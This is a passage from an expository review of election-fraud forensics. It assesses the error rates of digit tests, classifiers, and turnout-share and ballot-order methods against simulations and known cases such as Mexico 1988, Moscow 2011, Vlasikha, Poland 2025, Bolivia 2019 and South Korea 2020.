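The objection about size makes little difference. In the simulations where district sizes varied around an average of 1,000 voters, which is realistic for a precinct, 26 of 70 honest sets (37%) failed the test, as did 31 of 70 rigged ones (44%). The objection about realism is sound, so nobody should quote these percentages as error rates for real elections. The objection about bell curves applies to the test as much as to the simulation. If bell-shaped variation among voters is enough to make honest counts fail, an analyst can rely on the test only with separate evidence that honest counts would pass.

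Mebane agrees with his critics on the central point, that an average second digit different from 4.187 is not evidence of fraud. He gives the example of Los Angeles, where the second digits of the presidential vote counts in 2000 and 2004 were far from the expected values but no one seriously suspected massive fraud. He proposes adjusting the expected digits for strategic voting, but that would be a different test, with error rates that depend on how well the analyst could predict such voting in an honest election. Levin and Alvarez observe in *Introduction to the Virtual Issue* that both sides want a behavioural theory to underpin such tests. Until there is one, comparing digits with the fixed Benford average is not a usable test for fraud.

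### Tampering with real returns

In *The Fingerprints of Fraud*, Mack (2016) avoided much of the argument about realism by starting from the actual results of Canada's 2008 federal election, for which she knew of no fraud allegations. The Conservatives had finished 12 seats short of a majority, and Mack simulated rigging in 15 districts that they had lost by less than five percentage points. She varied the number of polling stations affected, the size of the resulting Conservative lead and how closely the riggers coordinated. She repeated each combination 1,000 times per district and applied the chi-square version of the second-digit test at the 5% level.

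| How the riggers acted | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|
| Added the same number of votes at every rigged station | about 70% |
| Added slightly different numbers at each station | about 50% |
| Acted independently at each station | 20% |

The rate reached 70% only when the riggers tampered with about three quarters of the stations and gave the Conservatives a 35-point lead. Even then it varied widely between districts. Mack thinks fraud this uniform is conceivable only in a case like voting-machine software altered to add the same number of votes almost everywhere.

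To measure false positives, Mack fitted a statistical model to each district's real results and used it to generate honest variations on them. The test should have flagged 5% of these, but it flagged 13% in the 15 districts and 33% across all 308. If riggers acted independently, it would catch at most 20% of the fraud while flagging 13% of honest results in the same districts. The last-digit test had a much lower false positive rate of 5.3% across the country. It caught less than 10% of the fraud, but it is meant to catch only invented totals, and Mack's riggers had not invented any.

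In another chapter, written with Susumu Shikano, she took one district each from France, Finland and Russia that had passed both digit tests and gave every vote to a single candidate. The French and Finnish results still passed both tests. The number of ballots cast at a polling station is a real count with ordinary digits, so copying it into a candidate's column creates no unusual digit pattern. The manipulation would be obvious from the candidate's vote share, which would be 100% at every station.

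### Students as forgers

The last-digit test depends on the claim that people are bad at inventing random numbers. In *Election fraud, digit tests and how humans fabricate vote counts*, Mack and Stoetzer (2019) examined how far that claim helps to catch forgers. At the University of Konstanz, 104 students received genuine Canadian results from 90 polling stations, with letters in place of party names, and had to make the runner-up win. Three groups of 26 could edit the figures and had to produce a winning margin of up to 5, 10–20 or 40–50 percentage points. A fourth group also had to produce a margin of up to 5 points, but had to fill in blank sheets. The students had a financial incentive to make their sheets look genuine, because other participants then judged them.

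The last-digit test caught 21% of the forgeries, according to Mack and Stoetzer, in *Detecting election fraud*, and only one of 26 in the group that edited results to reach the smallest margin. The psychological claim itself held up. The students did not produce random last digits, and they avoided 0 and 5 in particular. But they also cheated in ways that left the last digits alone. Mack gives these averages from the same experiment:

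| Group | Party B's counts changed | Party B's last digits changed | Stations where A and B swapped totals | Rise in the chi-square statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margin, editing | 39% | 28% | 8% | 0.4 |
| Small margin, blank sheets | 70% | 59% | 17% | 5.7 |
| Medium margin | 77% | 51% | 6% | 9.0 |
| Large margin | 94% | 53% | 2% | 5.3 |

Swapping the two leading parties' totals at a polling station leaves every digit genuine, and seven well-chosen swaps were enough to reverse the overall result. Students who needed a large margin often changed only the leading digits. Changing 84 votes to 184, for example, adds 100 votes without altering the last digit. As a result, the large-margin group changed nearly all of party B's counts but hardly more of its last digits than the medium-margin group did. The two groups' test statistics did not differ significantly.

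The small number of polling stations also made detection harder. Suppose a forger invents every count, uses 0 and 5 half as often as chance would produce them, and uses the other eight digits equally often. With 90 stations, the chi-square statistic averages about 14.6, below the threshold of 16.9. With 900 stations, it averages about 65, and the test would almost certainly detect the forgery. The 21% detection rate therefore applies to one forger with 90 stations. Sheets pooled from a whole region might clearly fail the test, provided the forgers had similar habits and had rewritten most of the counts.

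Mack's dissertation and her later article with Stoetzer differ slightly on what share of the last digits a forger must change for the test to detect fraud. The dissertation's statistical model predicts that a typical 90-station forgery would pass the test even if the forger had changed all of the last digits. Mack and Stoetzer conclude that the test can indicate fraud, but only when the forger has changed a substantial share of them.

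German students may also forge differently from election officials elsewhere. The participants hardly raised turnout, and Mack attributes this partly to Germans associating very high turnout with the rigged elections of the former East Germany. In Russia, by contrast, thousands of polling stations have reported turnout near 100%. The students also avoided 0 and 5, the most common last digits in the suspect Nigerian and Afghan returns that earlier researchers had analysed. Mack suspects that the test detected rounding in those returns, which need not be fraud.

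### Classifiers trained on synthetic elections

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. Cantú and Saiegh (2011), in *Fraudulent Democracy?*, built one to sort elections in the province of Buenos Aires between 1931 and 1941, a period known in Argentina as the "infamous decade". Too few real elections had labels known to be correct, so they generated 10,000 synthetic ones to train it, each with two parties and 100 districts. A party's vote count in a district was its general level of support multiplied by a random number drawn from Benford's distribution.

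They rigged about half of these elections by taking 30% of party A's votes in every district and giving party B 1.2 votes for each one taken, so an 800–640 win for A became a 928–560 win for B. They chose these values because the resulting simulated counts resembled the real returns of 1931 and 1935.

The naive Bayes classifier used two features, the average first digit of the counts and the share of counts starting with 1. First digits are more informative here than in counts from single polling stations, because these counts came from whole districts of 7 to 78 polling stations. The classifier estimates how many times more common each feature's value is among rigged training elections than among clean ones. It multiplies these ratios as if the features were independent, and labels the election fraudulent if the product is greater than 1.

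The researchers labeled each election in the training data according to whether they had rigged it. For the real elections, they used the prevailing view of historians, who consider those of 1935, 1936 and 1941 fraudulent and those of 1931 and 1940 clean. The classifier's results matched that view in all five cases.

Classifying five out of five elections correctly is weaker evidence than it sounds. Cantú and Saiegh used the 1931 and 1935 elections to tune the simulation, so only three tested it independently, and coin tosses would get all three right one time in eight. The Conservatives, the accused party, also outpolled their rivals in all three supposedly fraudulent elections and in neither of the clean ones, so a rule that called every Conservative victory a fraud would also have scored five out of five. The analysis left out six large urban districts where fraud was reportedly rare,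 which could have been used to check for false positives.

The fraud was also extreme. In the district of General Sarmiento, the opposition Radicals won by 1,573 votes to 1,341 in 1931 and lost by 3,000 to 40 in 1935. Detecting fraud on that scale is weak evidence that the classifier can detect subtler cases. The synthetic honest elections were built to follow Benford's distribution, so the classifier depends on the assumption that real honest elections follow it too, which Deckert and his colleagues dispute.

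Saiegh (2025), in *Francisco Cantú as a Pioneer in the Application of Machine Learning (ML)*, credits this work with inspiring later advances, including Cantú's use of neural networks to study a Mexican presidential election. Analysts can also use synthetic data to train a classifier to flag individual precincts. They model what a clean election would look like across all precincts, generate results from that model, and add ballot stuffing or another type of fraud to some of them. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then learns to distinguish the clean results from the altered ones. Its flags on real precincts depend on how accurate the initial model of clean voting was.

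Training on real elections avoids synthetic data, but someone must first judge each election. Montgomery and colleagues (2015) trained their model this way, combining forensic measures with information about each country in a sum of many small decision trees. Mack doubts that the second-digit test, one of their inputs, contributed anything but noise, and she warns that combining unreliable indicators can lead to false accusations. A trained classifier can learn to give a useless input little weight, so the warning applies more to analysts who count how many tests an election fails.

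The labels are a harder problem, because a classifier trained on expert judgements learns to reproduce them, including any mistakes the experts tend to make. If the experts suspected an election partly because its numbers looked odd, a matching result from the classifier is not independent confirmation of fraud.

### How far the error rates apply

Each study's error rates apply only to the kinds of fraud and honest election that the researchers chose. In Mack's 15 districts, the best detection rate fell from about 70% to 20% when the riggers stopped coordinating. The false positive rate rose from 13% to 33% when she included the rest of the same country in the same year. More simulations would make these figures more precise, but no more applicable to other countries or kinds of fraud.

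Trained classifiers depend on the simulation even more, because it determines their decision rule as well as their measured error rate. Cantú and Saiegh's synthetic fraud always moved votes from one party to the other, in every district and at a constant rate. Their classifier therefore has to label ballot stuffing in a handful of districts as either clean or fraudulent, even though it resembles neither kind of election in the training data. The same limit applies to AI agents that researchers test on synthetic returns.

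Poor results in these studies are more informative than good ones. Mack's most uniform fraud was close to ideal for the second-digit test, yet the test still missed about three cases in ten. There is little reason to expect it to do better when riggers are less uniform. A good result may only mean that the researchers tested the method on the fraud they had designed it to find. In a stricter trial, one team would rig the returns and a second team would look for the fraud without knowing how the first had done it.

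## Tests against elections where the truth is known

Analysts can check a detection method against some real elections that left evidence besides the vote totals. This evidence may be a strong presumption of honesty, a surviving tally sheet, the effect of an observer's presence or a recount of the ballots. It rarely covers every polling station, so most of these checks measure either false alarms or missed fraud, but not both.

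### German federal elections

If a test fails often in elections that hardly anyone doubts, its false positive rate is probably high. *Searching for electoral irregularities in an established democracy* (Breunig and Goerres, 2011) applied the second-digit test to precinct results from Germany's federal elections between 1990 and 2005. German voters cast one vote for a local candidate and another for a party list. Of 190 state-level tests on the party-list votes, 51 (27%) failed, while chance would account for about ten at a 5% threshold. The candidate votes, where fraud would have been most useful, showed no evidence of systematic fraud.

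Breunig and Goerres looked for explanations of the 51 failures rather than dismissing them as false alarms. Failures were no more common in eastern states than in western ones, which is evidence against the idea that newer democracies count votes less carefully. They were more common in states where one party dominated, and the researchers suggested that vote counters' party loyalties might be the reason.

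In *When does the second-digit Benford's Law-test signal an election fraud?*, Shikano and Mack (2011) applied the standard test to the 2009 German federal election, which drew no serious allegations of fraud. The test indicated fraud in a number of constituencies. They then simulated elections to find out how large the test statistic normally gets. When they used that threshold instead of the textbook one, no significant deviation remained. The statistic tended to be high where precincts resembled one another and vote counts fell within a particular range. States with a dominant party may have more precincts of that kind, which would explain their test results without any role for the counters' loyalties.

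The German results are only presumed honest, and some precincts surely made mistakes. But it is much more plausible that the expected digits were wrong than that more than a quarter of the state-level results were. The failure rate is also close to the 33% that Mack later measured on simulated honest results across Canada. Thresholds set by simulation can reduce false alarms, but they require a new model of honest voting for each country.

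### Mexico's altered tally sheets

The tally sheets from Mexico's presidential election of July 1988 contain evidence of fraud. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had won every presidential election since 1929. On election night, officials stopped publishing results when 2% of the tally sheets had been counted and the PRI's candidate, Carlos Salinas, was in a very close race with Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas. Three days later they resumed the count in 300 district councils, where the PRI had a majority and could amend the figures from any polling station. They declared Salinas the winner with 50.4%. A member of another party described one station where the parties' certified copy of the tally sheet recorded 232 votes for the PRI, while the sheet used in the district count recorded 1,422.

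The government destroyed the ballots in 1992, so nobody can recount them, but the tally sheets survived in the National Archive. Francisco Cantú, one of the two researchers who developed the Argentine classifier, photographed more than 53,000 of the sheets and trained a neural network to recognise altered numbers. The network passes small filters over each image. The first filters detect lines and curves, and later ones detect combinations of these, such as a crossed-out figure or a digit squeezed in at a different slant.

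Cantú labelled 1,050 images by hand, half as altered and half as unaltered. He took many of the altered examples from districts where officials or party representatives had reported tampering, and he included sheets with harmless corrections among the unaltered ones so that the network would learn the difference. In separate checks, 200 online respondents and four students, who did not know his labels, largely agreed with them. He trained the network on 900 of the images and tested it on the other 150, repeating this 20 times with new random splits. On average, it correctly classified 89% of the test images (85% of the altered sheets and 93% of the unaltered ones). It did better on the unaltered sheets because Cantú had set it to call a sheet altered only if that was at least twice as probable as the alternative.

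On the rest of the archive, the network classified about 30% of the sheets, some 16,000, as altered. That figure mixes correct flags with false ones, but the error rates make it possible to separate them. If π is the true share of altered sheets, then

0.85π + 0.07(1 − π) = 0.30,

which gives π ≈ 0.29. The false flags and the missed sheets nearly cancel out. Precision comes to about 84%, so roughly one flagged sheet in six would be innocent. The national estimate is therefore sturdier than any accusation against a particular polling station.

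Cantú also ran the network on sheets from Mexico's 2015 legislative election, when all parties watched the count and nobody had raised concerns about the tallies. It flagged 5% of them, many because the image was misaligned. Among the sheets from 1988, it flagged fewer than 3% in Mexico City and 66% in the state of Tlaxcala, a gap that a false positive rate of a few per cent cannot produce.

The network's results for the 1988 election can also be checked without relying on anyone's reading of handwriting. Voters received ballots for president and Congress at the same time, so the two vote totals should be similar. In two districts of Puebla, however, officials reported about 50,000 votes for Congress and more than 100,000 for president. The network had flagged 63% and 70% of the sheets in those districts.

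The 85% detection rate is probably too high for the archive as a whole, because Cantú chose blatant alterations as his examples. The network also cannot detect a stuffed ballot box or a sheet that officials replaced entirely, and it does not measure how many votes the PRI stole. Salinas's median share was 65% on the altered sheets, against an average of 47% on the others. Part of that gap may reflect where officials tampered, since they had the most freedom in PRI strongholds, where the opposition often had nobody present.

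### Observers in Moscow

Direct evidence of how much fraud changed a result is rarer still. In Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues worked with a volunteer group, Citizen Observer, that sent observers to 156 of Moscow's 3,164 ordinary polling stations. If chance decides which stations get observers, the voters at both sets of stations should be alike on average, and an analyst can attribute any difference in the results to the observers without a theory of how honest votes are distributed.

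The team selected polling stations systematically, taking the first in each district and then every 25th (Zakharov 2012, *2011 Russian legislative elections*). This is as good as random selection unless the first station on a list tends to be unusual. The organisers kept the choice secret from officials and observers until the last possible moment, according to Princeton University's account of the experiment. Otherwise, officials could have moved the fraud to nearby stations, and the comparison would have exaggerated it.

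United Russia officially won 46.6% of the vote in Moscow. Observers reduced its share by 10.8 percentage points, according to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013). The researchers treat this as a minimum. In their abstract, which Election Updates reproduces, they put the party's true share at least 11 points below the official one. Observers did not stop all the cheating. They recorded serious violations at 43 stations and none at 75, and did not obtain a copy of the count at the other 38.

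These results support the main idea behind turnout-share tests. *Election Fraud*, a policy brief on the experiment, compares three groups of stations and finds that turnout followed much the same pattern as United Russia's share, but other parties' shares did not. At stations with substantial fraud, United Russia's results centred on about 55%.

The experiment also allows an estimate of how much of the fraud a turnout-share test could detect. According to figures in Kalinin's *Validation of the Finite Mixture Model Using Quasi-Experimental Data and Geography*, turnout was 6.4 points lower at stations with observers. If turnout elsewhere was 60%, United Russia's 46.6% share there equalled 28.0% of registered voters. With observers, it would have had 35.8% of a 53.6% turnout, or 19.2% of registered voters. Cheating therefore added votes equal to 8.8% of registered voters, with 6.4% coming from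 people who had not voted and 2.4% from supporters of other parties. On these figures, nearly three quarters of the false votes were additions, which turnout-share tests are built to detect, and the rest were switched.

That agreement is about the mechanism and does not validate any particular total. The estimate by Klimek and colleagues for the same election is a share of units across the whole country, so it is not directly comparable with a share of votes in one city.

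Kalinin used the experiment to check an early version of Mebane's mixture model station by station. In a second comparison, he matched stations that had ballot scanners, which make stuffing and switching harder, with similar stations that had none.

| Difference, in percentage points | Stations with observers | Stations with scanners |
|---|---|---|
| United Russia's share | −10.8 | −19.3 |
| Turnout | −6.4 | −11.8 |
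| Model's estimate of incremental fraud | −4.5 | +11.1 |

The model passed the first comparison. In the second, it estimated more fraud at the stations where United Russia did much worse, which is the wrong direction. Kalinin concludes that the model seems to capture anomalies effectively, but the scanner result makes that hard to accept unless it can be explained. *On the likelyhood for finite mixture models and Kirill Kalinin's paper* (2019), a reply in the same journal, reports an error in the model's published formula and notes that the model's results differ significantly from those that Klimek and colleagues obtained with a simpler method.

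Kalinin also describes how he and Mebane compared the mixture model with Shpilkin's turnout-share method on the 2016 parliamentary election. The two methods roughly agreed on which regions had the most fraudulent votes, but not on how many such votes there were. When Kalinin and Mebane checked both methods against one analyst's subjective ratings of the regions, Shpilkin's method was better at distinguishing average fraud from none, and the mixture model was better at distinguishing strong fraud from average.

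In the same 2011 election, however, 768 observers went to randomly assigned polling stations in 21 Russian cities, and *Election observer effects* (Buzin, Brondum and Robertson, 2016) found only small effects on turnout and on the ruling party's vote. There may have been less fraud in those cities than in Moscow, or the observers may have failed to prevent it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures only the fraud that observers deter.

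Estimates for recent Russian elections have no comparable check. Khairutdinov's estimate for the Duma election of September 2026 comes from the published returns alone. For elections up to the presidential vote of 2024, the dataset *RED* includes the last digits of turnout percentages and incumbents' shares, but it presents them as correlates of fraud and does not measure the extent of fraud. The Moscow experiment remains relevant to such estimates, but officials' methods have changed since 2011. Voting now often lasts three days, so ballots spend two nights out of observers' sight.

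### Swapped ballots in Vlasikha

Vlasikha, a closed military town near Moscow, held a council election over three days in September 2024. Each night, officials sealed the day's ballots in numbered security bags and locked them in a safe. Candidates and observers filmed the bags and, on the third day, most of the count. Vadim Makarov, a physicist and member of the town's election commission, and the mathematician Andrey Podlazov could therefore compare statistical and physical evidence for all nine polling stations.

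The physical evidence comes from the ballot bags. On many of them, the sealing tape in the morning was narrower than the tape of the night before, or its serial number had different spacing. Podlazov and Makarov (2024), in *Dual approach to proving electoral fraud via statistics and forensics*, conclude that the culprits had factory-made duplicates of the tape with identical numbers and used them to reseal the bags after swapping the ballots. At station 219, the culprits swapped a whole bag and forged the signatures on it. In total, at least 11 bags holding 1,479 ballots showed tampering.

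The statistical evidence is the order in which officials read out the ballots. Voters could choose up to five of 11 candidates, so honest ballots vary widely. One test calculates the probability of the longest unbroken run of ballots that all include, or all omit, a given candidate. The other counts how often the sequence switches between ballots with and without that candidate, since bundles of identical ballots cause too few switches. The tests need no assumptions about turnout or party support, but both assume that neighbouring ballots are independent, which is reasonable after the ballots have fallen into a box and been tipped out in a heap.

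At station 220, three blocks of identical ballots for the same five pro-government candidates interrupted an otherwise mixed count. There were 129 such ballots, exactly as many as the first day's bag had held. At this station and four others, the probability of such a sequence arising by chance was below one in a billion. The statistics and the photographs both indicated fraud at seven of the nine stations and an honest count at one. At the ninth, the statistics indicated fraud and the photographs were inconclusive.

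Eight matches out of nine overstates the tests' independent success. At station 217, where officials had stirred the ballots thoroughly, the original tests gave a result about as suspicious as the one for station 215, which was honest. Podlazov and Makarov then improved the test by treating a vote for all five leading candidates as a single event. The new version put the chance of an innocent explanation at station 217 at about six in a thousand trillion, and found nothing suspicious at station 215. They made this change after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on another election. One honest station is also too few to establish a false positive rate.

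The same pair also estimated the genuine result, in *Statistical study of the transcript of vote counts in multi-member constituencies*, from how often voters chose the same candidates together. For each candidate, they calculate what share of each rival's voters also chose that candidate, then add up the ten shares. In an honest count, this sum should be proportional to the candidate's own share of the vote, so the 11 candidates should lie on a straight line through zero. Stuffed ballots for a fixed list push the listed candidates off the line. The analyst subtracts ballots for that list from the totals until the points are as close to the line as possible, and the number subtracted is the estimate of the fraud.

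The bags provide a check on these estimates because the number of false ballots should not exceed the number of ballots in the opened bags. The table below leaves out the honest station and station 213, where what happened to one bag is unknown.

| Station | Ballots in compromised bags | Estimated false ballots |
|---|---|---|
| 212 | 274 | 167 |
| 214 | 285 | 260 |
| 216 | 181 | 105 |
| 217 | 177 | 165 |
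| 218 | 544 | 518 |
| 219 | 131 | 62 |
| 220 | 129 | 81 |

The estimates stay within the limit at all seven stations, but they may be too low. At station 220, the model classifies 48 of the 129 suspicious ballots as genuine, which is hard to believe because the number of suspicious ballots matches the contents of the bag.

Officially, the Communists won none of the 15 council seats. The reconstruction, combined with the electronic votes, gives them nine and United Russia six. The electronic votes alone would have given the Communists six. Podlazov and Makarov argue that electronic voters were more loyal to the authorities than paper voters, because online voting peaked during working hours on the Friday, a sign of pressure from employers. If so, the Communists should have done at least as well on paper, which is consistent with the reconstruction. No authority has tested any of this. Courts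 declined four lawsuits on a technicality, and the used bags from station 217 were destroyed "as garbage" without being examined after police had seized them.

### Poland's recounts

Unlike in Vlasikha, officials examined ballots after Poland's presidential runoff of 1 June 2025. Karol Nawrocki, the candidate of the opposition Law and Justice party, beat Rafał Trzaskowski by 10,606,877 votes to 10,237,286, according to Polskie Radio. Reports soon followed that some polling stations had credited each candidate with the other's votes. Inspectors examined the ballots from ten stations and found such swaps at seven, as Radio Kraków's *W 7 z 10 komisji obwodowych doszło do zamiany głosów* reported.

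Krzysztof Kontek, a statistician at the Warsaw School of Economics, made a much larger claim. He identified almost 1,500 stations where Nawrocki had done better than comparison with other stations would suggest, and estimated the excess at 300,000 to 500,000 votes. The margin of victory was about 370,000, so if Kontek was right, Nawrocki might not have been the real winner. Other experts objected that the analysis was selective, according to Brussels Signal's *Polish justice minister demands vote recount in almost 1500 polling districts* (2025). The justice minister, Adam Bodnar, asked for a recount at 1,472 stations, less than 5% of the country's total, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish justice minister requests recount of presidential election votes* (2025).

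Prosecutors eventually examined 250. A political scientist at the University of Warsaw had built a statistical model that rated the risk of error as "very high" at 145 stations and "high" at 104, and one more came from a separate complaint. Notes from Poland's *Polish prosecutors reveal ballot errors in presidential election* (2025) gives the results:

| Finding | Stations |
|---|---|
| No discrepancy | 166 |
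| Some or all of Trzaskowski's votes counted for Nawrocki | 42 |
| Some or all of Nawrocki's votes counted for Trzaskowski | 34 |
| Only isolated valid ballots treated as invalid | 8 |

Officials had swapped the candidates' entire totals at 16 of these stations. Overall, Nawrocki had received 1,538 votes too many and Trzaskowski 1,541 too few. Correcting this narrows the margin by 3,079 votes, or less than 1%, and does not change the outcome. Kontek's lower figure implies an average of about 200 extra votes for Nawrocki at each of his stations. The prosecutors found an average of six at the stations that another model had rated most suspect. They did not recount all of Kontek's stations, but an excess as large as he estimated should have been obvious in a sample chosen for its anomalies.

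The model's precision was 34% if every discrepancy counts as a success, which is a good rate for choosing where to recount. The correct flags marked errors in the count, which were not necessarily fraud.

Batorski, Flis and Szulc (2025) published a separate model in *Fałszerstwa czy fałszywe alarmy?* shortly before the prosecutors reported. It predicted each station's runoff result from its first-round votes. Supporters of eliminated candidates moved in consistent ways. Almost all of Adrian Zandberg's voters went to Trzaskowski, for example, and 87% of Sławomir Mentzen's went to Nawrocki. The model explained more than 99.6% of the variation in each candidate's votes between ordinary stations, so a large error stood out. At station 95 in Kraków, Trzaskowski officially had 540 votes and Nawrocki 1,132. The model predicted 1,133 and 539, almost exactly the reverse.

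The analysts flagged 138 stations whose results were more than three standard deviations from the prediction. If honest deviations follow a bell curve, about 86 stations would exceed that threshold by chance, leaving roughly 52, or 38%, that need another explanation. That share is close to the precision that prosecutors found for the Warsaw model, although the two models did not flag the same set of stations. At a threshold of four standard deviations, the expected number of false flags falls to two.

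Early inspections had already shown where this model succeeded and failed. It detected the confirmed swaps, except where the two candidates were nearly level and a swap would hardly matter. It also detected three stations that had misassigned large bundles of votes. It missed a station in Katowice that had credited each candidate with 13 invalid votes and one in Zabrze with a single misplaced ballot, and it flagged a station in Tarnów where the inspectors found the count correct.

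Which candidate the flagged results favored also matters for Kontek's claim. Trzaskowski did better than predicted at 89 of the 138 stations, by 7,727 votes in total, and Nawrocki did better than predicted at the other 49, by 5,512 votes. Anyone who counted only Nawrocki's surpluses would have found thousands of suspicious votes, even though Trzaskowski's surplus was larger.

Batorski and colleagues acknowledge that their method could not detect fraud spread evenly over most stations, but they consider such fraud extremely unlikely because more than a quarter of a million people were involved in the count. Prosecutors recounted almost no stations that the Warsaw model had rated as safe, so nobody knows how many errors it missed. Recounting a few hundred randomly chosen stations would have provided an estimate.

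### A short list of checks

As late as 2019, Kalinin wrote that no study had established which forensic method was most valid. Later checks have not settled this because they tested different methods on different elections. German results count against the second-digit test, the mixture model had mixed results in one city, and the transcript tests were checked on nine polling stations in one town. None of these elections provides both a dependable detection rate and a dependable false positive rate for the same method on the same kind of fraud.

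Methods that use data beyond a single election's vote totals have had the better results so far. Cantú used the handwriting on the tally sheets, Podlazov and Makarov used the order of the ballots, and the Polish analysts used the same voters' choices in the previous round. Each of these records helps rule out innocent explanations that vote totals alone cannot. Turnout-share tests come next, since the Moscow experiment confirmed that fraud raised turnout and the ruling party's share together, though not that the tests measure the amount of fraud correctly. The fixed second-digit test comes last because it failed more than a quarter of the time in a country where hardly anyone suspected fraud.

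## Disputed elections: what became of the statistical alerts

Researchers checked the methods described above long after the votes were in. In a live dispute, politicians, observers and crowds respond to an alert within days, usually without any ground truth to check it against.

### Bolivia, 2019

Evo Morales sought a fourth term as Bolivia's president on 20 October 2019. He needed a lead of ten percentage points over the runner-up, Carlos Mesa, to avoid a runoff. On election night, with about 84% of the preliminary count complete, the electoral authority put his lead at 7.87 points. It then published nothing for almost 24 hours. The next update, at about 99%, put his lead at 10.15 points. If polling tables were of similar size, Morales must have led by about 23 points at the tables added in between, about three times his earlier lead.

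The Organization of American States (OAS), which was observing the election, expressed "deep concern and surprise" the same day. In a later analysis, it plotted Morales's share of the vote against the progress of the count and reported a "massive and unexplainable surge" in the last 5%. On 10 November it published a preliminary audit, which listed the late shift among several problems. Morales agreed to a new election that afternoon. Hours later the heads of the military and the police asked him to resign, and he fled to Mexico.

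The best-known rebuttal came out seven months later. *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez, 2020) reported nearly identical patterns in the previous election, which nobody had contested. The 2022 version explains how an honest count would produce them. Bolivia chooses its vote counters by lot from the voters registered at each table, so where voters have had little schooling, the counters have too. These counters take longer to count hundreds of ballots and fill in the form, and less-educated voters tended to support Morales. Small delays matter because more than 97% of the 34,555 tally sheets arrived within four and a half hours. At the busiest moment, a ten-minute delay moved a table from the 36th to the 46th percentile in the order of arrival.

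Operators at a central office had to verify each tally sheet before it joined the preliminary count. They drew sheets at random from those waiting, so when verification stopped overnight and a large pool built up, the order of counting changed abruptly. An honest count could therefore show sharp changes at particular moments, but the 95% mark, where the OAS had reported a surge, was not one of them. Idrobo and colleagues traced that surge to errors of method and coding, including one that sorted time stamps alphabetically instead of chronologically.

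Mebane (2019) also disagreed with the OAS. Its mixture model estimated that some of Morales's votes were "fraudulent" but too few to decide the result. Morales's lead in the final count was 10.57 points, about 35,000 votes more than he needed to avoid a runoff. The model has since produced false alarms in other elections, so its estimate is weak evidence in either direction.

The OAS stood by its conclusions and noted that its audit had also reported undisclosed computer servers and falsified tally sheets. Those findings do not depend on the trend in the count, so correcting the trend does not refute them. Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia's 2019 election was problematic. Here's why* defended the statistics as well, arguing that the late break "strains credulity".

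The economists Escobari and Hoover (2020) made a more elaborate case for fraud in *Evo Morales and Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, using the 2016 referendum on term limits, which Morales lost, as a control. Suppose support for Morales was 45% in 2016 and 40% in 2019 at tables counted before the pause, and 55% and 52% at tables counted after it. The gap between the two groups of tables grew from 10 points to 12, and Escobari and Hoover would attribute the extra two points to fraud. This assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same.

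The journal *World Development* published a version of the study in 2024. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2024) replied in *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* that the assumption fails. Morales's 2019 share had been catching up with his 2016 share for most of the evening, well before the pause, so it would probably have kept doing so without fraud. Any political change that widened the gap between town and country would have the same effect. *The Grand Switcheroo*, published by CEPR, a left-leaning Washington think tank, concludes that the supposed fraud almost entirely reflects the error in the assumption. Rosnick (2022) found that the economists' methods detect fraud where none exists.

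Escobari and Hoover estimate that the pause added about one point to Morales's margin at the affected tables. Those were roughly a sixth of the total, so the effect on the national margin would be less than 0.2 points, not enough to force a runoff. Their larger estimate, 2.88 points, would have forced one. It comes from treating the whole difference between the 2016 and 2019 trends as fraud that grew through the night, so it depends even more heavily on the assumption that honest trends do not change.

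They also cite photographs that volunteers took of tally sheets after the local counts. Another researcher compared 1,004 of these with the official results and reported discrepancies in 99% of cases and more votes than registered voters in 12%. This could be better evidence than any trend. But a 99% discrepancy rate could as easily result from a faulty comparison as from nearly universal forgery, and the photographs were not a random sample.

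Bolivian prosecutors, with help from foreign experts, later attributed the pause to a series of technical errors. Bolivia voted again in October 2020, and the candidate of Morales's party won in the first round with about 55% of the vote. Idrobo and colleagues show that the trend that helped bring down a president can be explained without fraud. They do not say that the 2019 count was honest, and the 2020 result does not show that it was.

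### South Korea, 2020

South Korea's Democratic Party won the parliamentary election of April 2020 by a landslide. Soon after, Mebane posted a working paper in which his model classified a significant share of the winning party's votes as "fraudulent". Votebeat's *A warning from Korea* (2026) reports that the data came from an anonymous user, whom Mebane called a "secret person", and appeared to be missing about 100,000 votes and one entire constituency. Mebane does not speak Korean and did not check his understanding of the system with local officials. Korean politicians and academics said he had misunderstood how the country reports its results.

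The paper cautioned that its "frauds" might not involve any bad actions and that statistics could not be definitive evidence. Little of that caution reached the public. Inbok Rhee, a political scientist at Yonsei University, told Votebeat that the Korean words used in the debate imply deliberate wrongdoing. Min Kyung-wook, a conservative who had lost his seat, wrote on Facebook that Mebane's second paper "reconfirms and strengthens" the suspicion of manipulation, according to Asia Business Daily. A summary he shared said the anomalies were too extreme to be explained by natural causes or strategic voting. The Korea Times (2020) traced the controversy to Mebane's analysis and described how hardline groups in the United States were exploiting it against South Korea's president.

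Other claims concerned small discrepancies in the records. Many districts recorded one more vote than voters, and a few recorded as many as ten more. 24-7 Press Release's *Academics and Scholars Find Numerous Statistical Anomalies*, which promoted the allegations, also quotes the election commission's explanation that ballots from different districts had probably got mixed together. These errors are far too small to produce a landslide.

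In South Korea, losing candidates filed more than a hundred lawsuits, and the Supreme Court ordered recounts of the paper ballots in several constituencies. The June 2021 recount in Min's constituency cut his opponent's lead from 2,893 votes to 2,614. The court found no evidence of rigging and dismissed his case in July 2022. Belief in fraud persisted after the ruling. Jung (2023), in *Fact Check*, examined a December 2023 video that still demanded an investigation.

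Mebane eventually took the paper down without a public explanation. He told Votebeat that it contained some errors and that he had chosen not to spend time fixing them.

After the election, Kuk, Lee and Rhee ran a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of Korean voters to test whether such research can change minds (*Does Exposure to Election Fraud Research Undermine Confidence in Elections?*). Those who read a hypothetical claim by a prominent foreign academic that fraud was substantially likely became more inclined to believe that fraud had occurred, less confident in the election and more supportive of an investigation. More than 30,000 people signed a petition for a full recount, and the authorities introduced hand counting for the 2024 election, partly to answer these doubts.

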